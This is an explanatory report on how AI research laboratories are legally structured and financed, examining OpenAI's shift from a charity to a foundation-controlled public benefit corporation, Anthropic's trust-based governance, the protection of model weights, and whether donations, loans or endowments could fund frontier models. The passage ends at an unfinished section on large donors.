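# Intellectual Property, Founder Control and the Survival of Charitable Missions in AI Research Organisations

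## Legal forms, property rights and the people with a claim on a laboratory

AI research laboratories take several legal forms. Many are divisions of large technology companies. Others belong to universities or governments, and a few began as charities, which must use their money for a public purpose. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best-known laboratory that started as a charity. Today a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a company, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has never been a charity, but its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

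Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, takes a great deal of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). By 2017 OpenAI's founders had come to doubt that donations would pay for this, according to the summary-judgment order in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought that lawsuit in 2024, and the defendants include OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. The order decided which of Musk's claims could go to trial, and its account of the facts is undisputed except where the court noted otherwise. Once a laboratory takes money from investors as well as donors, several groups have a claim on it. What each group can do depends on the laboratory's legal form, who owns the research, and what the group could refuse to supply.

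### Four legal forms

A board of directors has the final say in all four of the forms described here. The forms differ in who chooses the directors, who receives the surplus, and who can go to court when the directors fail in their duties.

A nonprofit is a corporation without owners. It may charge for its work and earn a surplus, but it must use that surplus for its purposes. The nondistribution constraint bars it from distributing the surplus to the people who control it, beyond reasonable pay for their work. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders to elect directors, the sitting directors usually choose their successors, though some nonprofits have members who vote. It also cannot raise money by selling shares. If the directors misuse its assets, the state's attorney general is the official most likely to sue.

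A charity is a nonprofit with a purpose that the law recognises as charitable, such as education or scientific research. Many other nonprofits, such as trade associations and social clubs, are not charities. In the United States, a charity can apply for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which frees most of its income from tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. Forming the nonprofit and obtaining the exemption are separate steps. OpenAI's founders formed the nonprofit in December 2015, but Musk first gave through YC.org, which accepted gifts on OpenAI's behalf as its fiscal sponsor until the exemption came through.

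Tax exemption does not change who picks the directors or who receives the surplus. The Internal Revenue Service can withdraw the exemption, but the power to enforce the charity's purpose in court still lies mainly with attorneys general. A charitable trust is property that its holder must by law use for a stated charitable purpose. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce such a trust in California. As the court recounted in *Musk v. Altman*, California judges have since allowed suits by others with a "sufficient special interest", who can include donors. Members of the public, for whose benefit the charity exists, generally cannot sue.

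In an ordinary company the shareholders hold all of these rights. They elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and receive the surplus as dividends or through a higher share price. A shareholder who believes the directors have harmed the company can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI Group, sets no minimum holding for such a suit, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook, so one share is enough.

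A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Its shareholders elect the directors and receive the surplus, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

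This duty is broad and hard to enforce. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so those people have no claim under the statute. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its own rules require publication. Before the final terms of October 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, objected that a PBC's directors would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. That is correct under Delaware's default rule, since directors must balance the three interests but need not put any of them first.

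Even among shareholders, few may be able to sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, with trading on Nasdaq due to start the next day. At that price, about 24,100 shares meet the threshold, which is within reach of a pension fund or a rich individual. OpenAI Group is unlisted, and Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*), so its shareholders need the full 2%. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion as of October 2025, which makes the whole company worth about $500 billion and a 2% holding about $10 billion.

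### Control without a share of the profits

Law and contracts settle many things in advance, such as wages, loan repayments and the price of cloud computing. Residual control is the right to decide what they leave open, such as whether to release a model this month or test it for another three months. In a corporation the board holds this right, and whoever can replace the board holds it indirectly. The residual claim is the right to whatever money remains after lenders, suppliers, staff and everyone else with a fixed entitlement have been paid.

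The owner of a corner shop has both residual control and the residual claim, so she bears the losses from her own bad decisions. In a large laboratory, different people often hold these two rights. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has a part in residual control of Anthropic but no residual claim. He is a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its mission. The Trust holds a special class of share, Class T, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, states that Class T carries no economic rights. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no shares in the company and take no part of its profits; they are paid only for their time and service.

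His role is limited. He acts jointly with the other trustees, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's Class N shares, described in the same filing, are the opposite case. They belong mainly to its strategic business partners and have the same economic rights as the publicly sold shares, but almost no votes.

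A charity can likewise control a company while owning a minority of it. Eldar and Orberg define nonprofit control as decisive influence over a for-profit subsidiary, typically through a majority of votes or the power to appoint the board. They name Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex among the companies that charitable foundations control. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time, although others own 74% of the shares. As in any nonprofit, the Foundation's board has residual control and nobody has a residual claim.

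### What a laboratory owns

A laboratory's main products are information, and the law treats different kinds of information differently. Copyright covers the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive use of an invention for a limited period, in return for a public explanation of how it works. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The table gives the usual position in the United States.

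| Product | Main protection | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Copyright in the text | The ideas and findings, which readers may use unless a patent covers them |
| Code | Copyright, if a person wrote it | What the code does; code that an AI system wrote entirely by itself |
| Model weights | Trade secret | Weights that the laboratory has published |
| Training methods | Trade secret, or a patent on a specific technical improvement | Abstract methods and routine uses of known techniques |
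| Staff know-how | Trade secret, for specific confidential information | General skill and experience, which no right covers |

Weights are the most valuable item in the table, and their legal status is the least certain. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a finished model as a small file that sets out the architecture and a much larger one that contains the weights, which are numbers expressing the connections between the network's artificial neurons. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, considers copyright in weights unlikely because copyright requires a human author and an automated training process produces these numbers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) adds that even if a court found a human author, it would probably treat weights as functional objects, which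 copyright does not cover. No US court had squarely recognised copyright in weights by the middle of 2026. Patents do not cover weights, because bare numbers do not fall into any category of patentable invention.

The remaining protection is trade secrecy, which needs no registration and can last indefinitely. Chambers lists precautions that courts tend to look for, including encryption, tiered access, staff training and confidentiality agreements. A trade secret can cover "negative know-how", the knowledge of which experiments failed, but it gives no protection against a rival who works out the same thing independently or by taking a product apart. A laboratory can sometimes patent a training method instead, which protects against independent inventors but requires the laboratory to disclose the method. The requirements for a patent are also fairly strict. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*,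 a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied generic machine-learning techniques to a new field.

Laboratories that publish their weights can still attach conditions. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes licences that limit commercial use or forbid using the weights to train a competing model. If weights have no copyright, though, these conditions depend on contract alone, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. When a charity has promised to share its research, as OpenAI's founders did, publishing the weights helps it keep that promise but gives up its strongest legal hold on its main product.

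### Assignment and licence

A laboratory can assign the rights to its research or license them. An assignment transfers ownership, and the laboratory keeps only the rights that the contract reserves. A licence gives permission to use the property, often for a fixed period or purpose, while the laboratory keeps ownership. An exclusive licence is closer to a sale, because the laboratory promises not to give anyone else the same permission while the licence lasts.

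In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit transferred ownership of "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed to its new for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. The transfer to the subsidiary had no end date, and from then on the nonprofit's influence over the research depended on its control of the subsidiary.

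### Founders, donors, employees and investors

Founders supply the purpose, the first recruits and their own reputations. The legal form largely determines what they keep afterwards. The founder of an ordinary company normally owns shares and keeps them after leaving or being dismissed. A nonprofit has no shares, so its founder holds only whatever seat or office the organisation's rules provide. Musk and Altman, for example, began as co-chairs of OpenAI's board. A founder without a seat can still withhold labour, contacts and public support.

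Donors give money without expecting a financial return. Once they have made a gift, their practical influence comes mostly from the possibility that they will give more. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in total. He paid in instalments, with $5 million a quarter for part of 2016 and 2017 and the rent on its offices until 2020, so he could withhold later payments.

Investors provide outside capital in expectation of a return, and they can write their conditions into a contract before they pay. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to put $1 billion into OpenAI's subsidiary in exchange for rights to up to $20 billion of its profits. It also agreed to build a supercomputer for OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud computing supplier. Microsoft was now an investor, a supplier and a licensee, and could in principle refuse to provide more money or, when the contracts came up for renewal, more compute.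 It agreed to invest another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

Employees supply labour and know-how. An employer can protect its documents and weights, but it loses a researcher's judgment when that researcher resigns. Laboratories commonly offer shares to retain staff, but a nonprofit has none to offer. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees to the for-profit subsidiary and announced that both they and investors could earn a return there. In October 2025 current and former employees, together with investors other than Microsoft, held 47% of OpenAI Group.

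### OpenAI's legal forms, 2015 to 2025

The first three dates come from *Musk v. Altman*, and the last comes from *Built to benefit everyone* by Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board.

- December 2015: OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit, which later gains 501(c)(3) status.
- March 2019: OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns (a limit on what investors may receive, with the excess going to the charity).
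- January 2023: OpenAI Global, LLC, the replacement for OpenAI LP, takes Microsoft's new investment.
- 28 October 2025: the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit it controls becomes OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares.

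## The argument that donations cannot pay for frontier AI

OpenAI's leaders have justified each change of legal form since 2019 mainly by the cost of the work. When they announced the first for-profit subsidiary that March, they wrote that it would help OpenAI raise capital while still serving its mission. In December 2024, when they proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, they wrote that they needed more capital than they had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. The same reasoning could apply to any charity that wants to build advanced AI. It has five steps:

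1. The charity's mission requires it to work on frontier models.
2. The cost of frontier models grows faster than donations do.
3. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, because of the nondistribution constraint.
4. Loans and retained earnings (surpluses kept from earlier years) cannot fill the gap in time.
5. So the mission needs outside capital, and investors will ask for returns and rights in exchange.

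Most of the public debate has been about money, and the evidence on that is good. But the cost of frontier models matters only to a charity that has to build them.

### Does the mission require frontier models?

A charity could try to make AI safer without training the largest models. It could study how models fail, test other developers' models before release, or train small models and publish their weights. In 2023 ARC Evals, a nonprofit project that later became METR, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it.

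OpenAI's founding purpose, as quoted in a court order in *Musk v. Altman*, was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". A charity that funded only small open models would satisfy that wording. But according to the same order, the founders also concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. That aim seems to require frontier models.

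OpenAI replied to the objection in its 2018 Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's effects on society because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". One reason to agree is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers without access to them would be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic gave this reason for its own frontier work in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). A second reason is that governments and rival companies may listen more closely to a leading developer than to an outside critic.

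The work of ARC Evals only somewhat weakens the point about access, because its staff could test GPT-4 only with OpenAI's permission, and a developer can refuse or set narrow terms. The point about influence is harder to answer, though a new competitor at the frontier also gives its rivals a reason to spend more and move faster.

OpenAI also promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. So OpenAI accepted that someone else's frontier model could fulfil its mission. The case for building its own then depends on a judgment that the other developers cannot be trusted, or would not listen. That judgment may well be right, but the cost of compute is not evidence for it.

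### What frontier models cost

Estimates of how fast training costs are growing range from about two to three and a half times a year. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the costs of 45 frontier models and found that they grew 2.4 times a year. It counted the electricity and the share of the hardware's useful life that each final training run used up, which gives a much lower figure than the purchase price of the chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. The same page reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing five by 1.49 gives about 3.4, which roughly matches the 3.5 estimate.

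The record cost of a single training run has risen more slowly. It has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database. That is about a doubling each year over the three years and four months to July 2026.

A simple model shows how soon costs overtake gifts. Suppose a charity receives D dollars in its first year and its income from gifts grows by a factor of h each year. A frontier model costs C at the start, and that cost grows by a factor of g each year. The two are equal when C·g^t = D·h^t, and solving for t gives:

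t = ln(D/C) / ln(g/h)

At one point Musk was giving $5 million a quarter, which makes D = $20 million a year. If the first model costs $5 million, g = 2.5 and h = 1.1, then t = ln(4) / ln(2.27), or about 1.7 years. The charity starts with four times the money it needs but falls short before the end of its second year.

The result is not sensitive to the estimate of g. Costs that double each year overtake giving after 2.3 years, and costs that grow 3.5 times a year overtake it after 1.2. Larger donations delay this surprisingly little. If giving starts at $200 million a year, costs overtake it after 4.5 years, and if it starts at $1 billion, after 6.5. The assumption that gifts grow 10% a year is also fairly optimistic, since total giving in the United States grew by 6.3% in 2024, before adjusting for inflation, according to the annual survey *Giving USA*.

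The model's weak point is its assumption that both growth rates stay constant. World spending on AI data centres and equipment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI notes that a further acceleration in compute production would require dramatic economic changes. Growth in training costs could slow for the same reason. If it slowed after costs had overtaken gifts, the gap would widen less quickly, but it would not close unless costs grew more slowly than gifts.

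OpenAI's fundraising fits the model reasonably well. When it launched in 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, but it later counted about $130.5 million in donations to the nonprofit. Musk testified in April 2026 that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms" (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion, or 26 times that sum. Microsoft agreed to invest another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, bringing its total commitment to about 340 times what Musk gave.

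This comparison may understate how much donors could have given. Musk cut back after falling out with the other founders, so his total does not show what he could have afforded. In November 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, were still presenting him with ways to raise more charitable money. Nobody knows how much a determined campaign for gifts would have raised, but it would have needed a great deal to match even Microsoft's first investment.

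### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend now

A frontier laboratory spends only a small part of its money on final training runs. It also pays for experiments, failed runs, staff and compute for answering customers' questions. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a minority of that on the final runs of models it released. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

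The two companies' finances now look very different. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It also expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated from Anthropic's filing that the company had positive free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) in the first half of 2026. The quarterly revenue figures in the table come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and the size of Anthropic's share offering comes from Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*.

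| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss in that quarter, including pay in shares | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Cash flow | –$45 billion expected for 2026 | +$3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Latest fundraising | $20 billion round, still open on 2 December | $81 billion share offering in November |
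| Valuation | $1.25 trillion sought in that round | $1.5 trillion at listing, $1.4 trillion in early December |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partner sales.

Donations on this scale are hard to imagine. Americans gave about $592.5 billion to all causes in 2024, according to *Giving USA*, and OpenAI's cash shortfall for 2026 equals about one-thirteenth of that total. But much of this money pays for serving more than a billion users and business customers across the industry, which a research charity would not have to do. Competition also raises the sums, because a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep up with its rivals' spending, which investors fund. Outside capital therefore causes part of the growth in costs that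 drives charities to seek it.

A charity that cannot afford to train frontier models could still train models that lag behind them, for much less money. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a frontier model from two years ago used one twenty-fifth of the compute used today. If the leading training run now costs $500 million, repeating the older one at today's prices would cost about $20 million, or one year of Musk's gifts at their peak. That figure excludes staff and experiments, and a two-year-old model may be useless for studying the newest dangers.

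### Why nonprofits exist, and why they lack capital

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the Yale legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation of why some organisations choose to be nonprofits. He started from cases in which buyers cannot check what they have paid for, a problem he called contract failure. Someone who pays a relief agency to feed strangers abroad, for example, cannot see whether the food arrived. If the agency had owners, they could deliver less and keep the difference. The nondistribution constraint on nonprofits removes much of that temptation, so donors are more willing to pay.

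OpenAI's first donors were in this position to an unusual degree. They were paying for AI that would be safe and benefit everyone, perhaps decades later. No donor could have inspected that product or specified it in a contract.

The same constraint keeps investors away. A share is valuable because it carries a residual claim, and a nonprofit has no such claim to sell. In a 1981 article on the tax exemption, Hansmann argued that nonprofits are therefore short of capital. They have to rely on unpredictable gifts, surpluses that build up slowly, and loans that will not cover the whole cost of a risky venture. He thought the tax exemption could be defended as rough compensation for this handicap.

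Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned the first part of this account into a formal model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). In the model, a founder sells something whose quality customers cannot verify before paying. A company's founder keeps every dollar saved by lowering quality, but a nonprofit's founder can take a surplus only as perquisites, such as pleasant offices or a lighter workload. Each dollar spent on perquisites is worth only d to her, where d is less than 1. She therefore gains less from lowering quality and lowers it less, and customers and donors pay more because they expect this.

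A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose customers pay a company $100 for a service that costs it $60 to provide, and pay a nonprofit $130 for a better version that costs $70. The company's founder keeps $40. The nonprofit's surplus is $60, which is worth 60d to its founder. If d is 0.8, she values it at $48 and prefers the nonprofit, even if she cares about nothing but herself. If d is 0.5, she values it at $30 and would rather own a company. (The full model also gives the founder some dislike of shoddy work, which this example leaves out.)

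A founder benefits from pleasant offices, but a pension fund in another city does not, so d is zero for the fund. The ban on distributing profits makes a nonprofit credible to donors, but it also makes the nonprofit worthless to shareholders.

In the model, founders may also have a reason to leave the nonprofit form that has nothing to do with a shortage of capital. People can enjoy only so much in perquisites, so d probably falls as the possible surplus grows. A founder who was content with a nonprofit when millions were at stake may therefore want a company once the stakes are billions. Some of the evidence in *Musk v. Altman* fits this explanation. Brockman's private notes from September 2017 include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Altman fits it less well, because he told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. This explanation and the need for capital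 could both be true, and the records from 2017 also show that the founders worried about capital.

The third premise is true, but only of shares in the nonprofit itself. A nonprofit may own a company that sells shares, as OpenAI did from 2019. It may also sell services, borrow, or barter with a supplier. In 2016 Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted compute in return for being named as a sponsor, without acquiring any ownership.

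### Loans and chips that lose value

Universities and nonprofit hospitals can borrow large sums because they have steady fee income and own buildings that keep much of their value. A research laboratory without products has little income, and its most expensive equipment is chips, which lose value faster than buildings.

Chips make poor collateral (property that a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying) because newer chips do the same work for less. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year as it did the year before, new equipment that matches a $100 chip will cost $67 after one year. The table compares this replacement cost with a $100 loan repaid in five equal yearly instalments.

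| Years since purchase | Still owed | Cost of equal performance from new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $67 |
| 2 | $60 | $45 |
| 3 | $40 | $30 |
| 4 | $20 | $20 |

A lender who seized the chips in the first three years would lose money. The actual risk is less regular, and a lender could be comfortable one year and badly exposed the next. Old chips can hold their price when chips are scarce, and in Epoch AI's data, price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation took over. A laboratory is also most likely to default when the whole industry is in trouble and few buyers would want its chips.

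Lenders have nevertheless found a way around the problem. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a single Anthropic building programme. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. About $15.2 billion more pays for data centres, and Google makes a similar promise.

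The interest rates show how much lenders worry about the collateral. A $24 billion portion backed by Broadcom pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5% and is repaid last. Some investors were therefore willing to lend against little more than Anthropic's promise to pay and ageing chips, but at a higher interest rate. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

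The fourth premise is too strong as a general claim, because loans can pay for a great deal of compute. It is less clear whether they could have done so for a charity. The lease does not require the tenant to have shareholders, and a nonprofit with Anthropic's revenue might get similar terms. But Anthropic also had billions of dollars from shareholders, whose money would be lost before the lenders' money. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2018. It opened its first commercial service in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, so earlier lenders would have been relying on income that did not yet exist.

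### Retained earnings and endowments

Retained earnings raise the same problem of timing, since a laboratory needs a good model before it can earn anything from one. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and collected $3.93 billion in cash from its operations in the first half of 2026. It spent $482 million of that on capital equipment, according to Tully. But it has also signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on compute and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months, Ortutay reported. In the third quarter it was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year. The extra $30 billion is more than four times its annualised free cash flow from the first half of 2026. Anthropic could cover the difference if its revenue kept growing by nearly half each quarter, but not if revenue stalled.

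Anthropic's finances cast some doubt on the capital argument. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion. By a rough estimate, Anthropic spent about $10 billion of its investors' money, net, to reach the frontier and become the industry's leader in revenue. That is about 75 times what donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit, but it is within reach of philanthropy, since the Gates Foundation planned to spend about $9 billion in 2026 alone.

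The money in the bank was still useful, however, because suppliers sign long contracts more readily with a customer that has $131 billion than with one that has nothing. The $10 billion figure is also known only in hindsight. In 2021 a donor would have had to promise that sum to a new laboratory that might have failed, as many do, and would have had no share of the gain if it succeeded.

An endowment would avoid the need to keep raising donations. Charities that want to last for ever commonly spend about 5% of their endowment each year, so a budget of $10 billion a year would require an endowment of $200 billion. That is more than twice the Gates Foundation's endowment, which was about $77 billion at the end of 2024. Anthropic's current compute spending of about $40 billion a year would require $800 billion.

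Such a fund would also have to grow with costs. Suppose a charity with $200 billion spent its endowment down, starting at $10 billion a year, with costs rising 2.5 times a year. The first three years would take $97.5 billion and the fourth would need $156 billion, so the charity would run out of money during the fourth year unless its investments did extraordinarily well. An endowment suits a charity with steady costs, such as a museum or an institute for safety research.

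The OpenAI Foundation now has something close to an endowment of this size. If it could sell its $130 billion stake in OpenAI Group at that valuation, the proceeds would support about $6.5 billion of spending a year at the 5% rate. This wealth comes from a company that investors financed, and most of it would disappear if the company failed.

### What investors asked for

Microsoft's profit rights were capped at $20 billion for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for its 2021 investment and, at first, $60 billion for its 2023 investment. The most it could receive per dollar invested fell from $20 to $6 as OpenAI became a less risky investment. Each new investment also gave Microsoft wider rights to use OpenAI's technology commercially.

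Later investors tied their money to OpenAI's legal form. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The press reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its conversion within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank announced the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed the 2025 recapitalisation on 28 October, before both deadlines.

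Investors disliked OpenAI's old structure but did not refuse to fund it. Under SoftBank's condition, keeping that structure could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, but it could still have received the other $20 billion, far more than donors had offered.

OpenAI's management, as well as the investors, had reasons to want the change. In February 2022, well before either round, Altman had shared plans for a restructuring with Microsoft. One aim, according to a document quoted in *Musk v. Altman*, was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". That risk arises when a charity's activities enrich private people. The investors' deadlines strengthened management's position.

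The investors also did not need everything that management had once wanted. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and SoftBank still completed its investment that December. The new shares gave investors an uncapped return. Foley (2026) recounts in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that the change also required Microsoft's agreement, and that OpenAI said it would buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Because OpenAI had already accepted outside capital, it needed an existing investor's consent before it could raise more on new terms.

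Anthropic's case shows that investors who are eager to buy will accept few rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board limits what shareholders can do. According to Anthropic, a company organised by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to stockholders, through a single special share with no economic rights. The public still bought $81 billion of shares that give them little say. The fifth premise is therefore right about returns, but control is negotiable, and a laboratory that investors badly want to own can keep most of it.

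### Is outside capital dependable?

Investors can also lose confidence, as many did in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI companies' shares fell broadly as investors worried about the industry's spending and a possible regulatory crackdown. Several technology companies withdrew plans to list their shares. Borrowing became more expensive too, partly because lenders feared AI companies had taken on too much debt.

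Landymore reported that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but cut the target to $20 billion after weak demand. Investors complained about its opaque finances and rate of spending. Deutscher described partial progress in early November (*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), but the company was still trying to close the round in early December. Even the full $20 billion would cover only about five months of its cash shortfall at the 2026 rate. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans expensive.

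OpenAI could raise money by listing its shares, but *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman said in September that this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of concerns about safety. If safety was the main reason for waiting, OpenAI gave up a source of capital for the sake of its mission. The weak market has since made waiting more costly, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

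The fall in share prices does not make donations a more reliable source of money than selling shares. Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record that same autumn, and no appeal for gifts could have raised as much. Rich technology donors also hold much of their wealth in the shares that fell, so their gifts would probably shrink too.

The laboratories' suppliers are exposed to the same markets. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If investors or lenders become less willing to fund these companies, the companies will have less to spend on the laboratories.

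The greater danger for a laboratory financed this way is the spending it has already committed to. A charity funded by donations can delay or shrink a training run when donations run short. Anthropic's October filing listed $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, and Tully calculated that the company cannot cancel about 70% of them by value, so it owes that $441 billion whether or not it uses the compute.

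## Laboratories that work without outside shareholders

Several AI laboratories have worked for years without selling shares to outsiders. If the capital argument is right, each would have either stayed away from the frontier or looked for investors as costs rose. Most stayed away, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the frontier in early 2025 on money from its founder's hedge fund, then took outside capital in June 2026.

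The table also includes Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It has funded itself from its own earnings for two decades, though it is not an AI laboratory.

| Organisation | Main source of money | Best-known output | Who sets the direction | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Paul Allen's fortune; spent $145 million in 2024 | OLMo language models | Its board, and its main donor through grants | Smaller models and applied work |
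| Kyutai | Three main donors; about €300 million at launch | Moshi, a speech model | Its donors and scientists | Speech models that need less compute |
| LawZero | Donors; about $30 million at launch | Research on "Scientist AI" | Yoshua Bengio and its board | Safety research |
| EleutherAI | Gifts and donated compute | GPT-NeoX-20B | Staff and volunteers | Smaller models for research |
| Mila | Governments, universities and companies | Early work on attention | Its professors and board | Academic research |
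| Apertus | Swiss public money and compute | Apertus 70B | Two federal universities and a computing centre | More than two years behind in compute |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund until June 2026 | R1, a reasoning model | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | Some months behind |
| Mozilla | Payments from Google; revenue of about $650 million in 2023 | Firefox | The Mozilla Foundation's board | Not an AI laboratory |

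### The gap between universities and companies

Companies have far more compute than universities do, and the gap opened before ChatGPT existed. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who found that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, measured by parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which are only a rough proxy for compute. That year the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its laboratory DeepMind alone. Researchers have gone where the funding is, and about 70% of new AI PhDs now enter industry, up from about 20% two decades ago.

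Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to industry.

Academics can still train models, but only small ones. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed university researchers about their equipment and measured how long it would take to reproduce published models on it. Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. With better-optimised training, four chips could reproduce it in 18 days.

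Pythia-1B used far less computation than frontier models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Pythia-1B has about 10⁹ parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 10⁹ × (3 × 10¹¹), or 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10²⁵, more than ten thousand times as many.

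### Large donors

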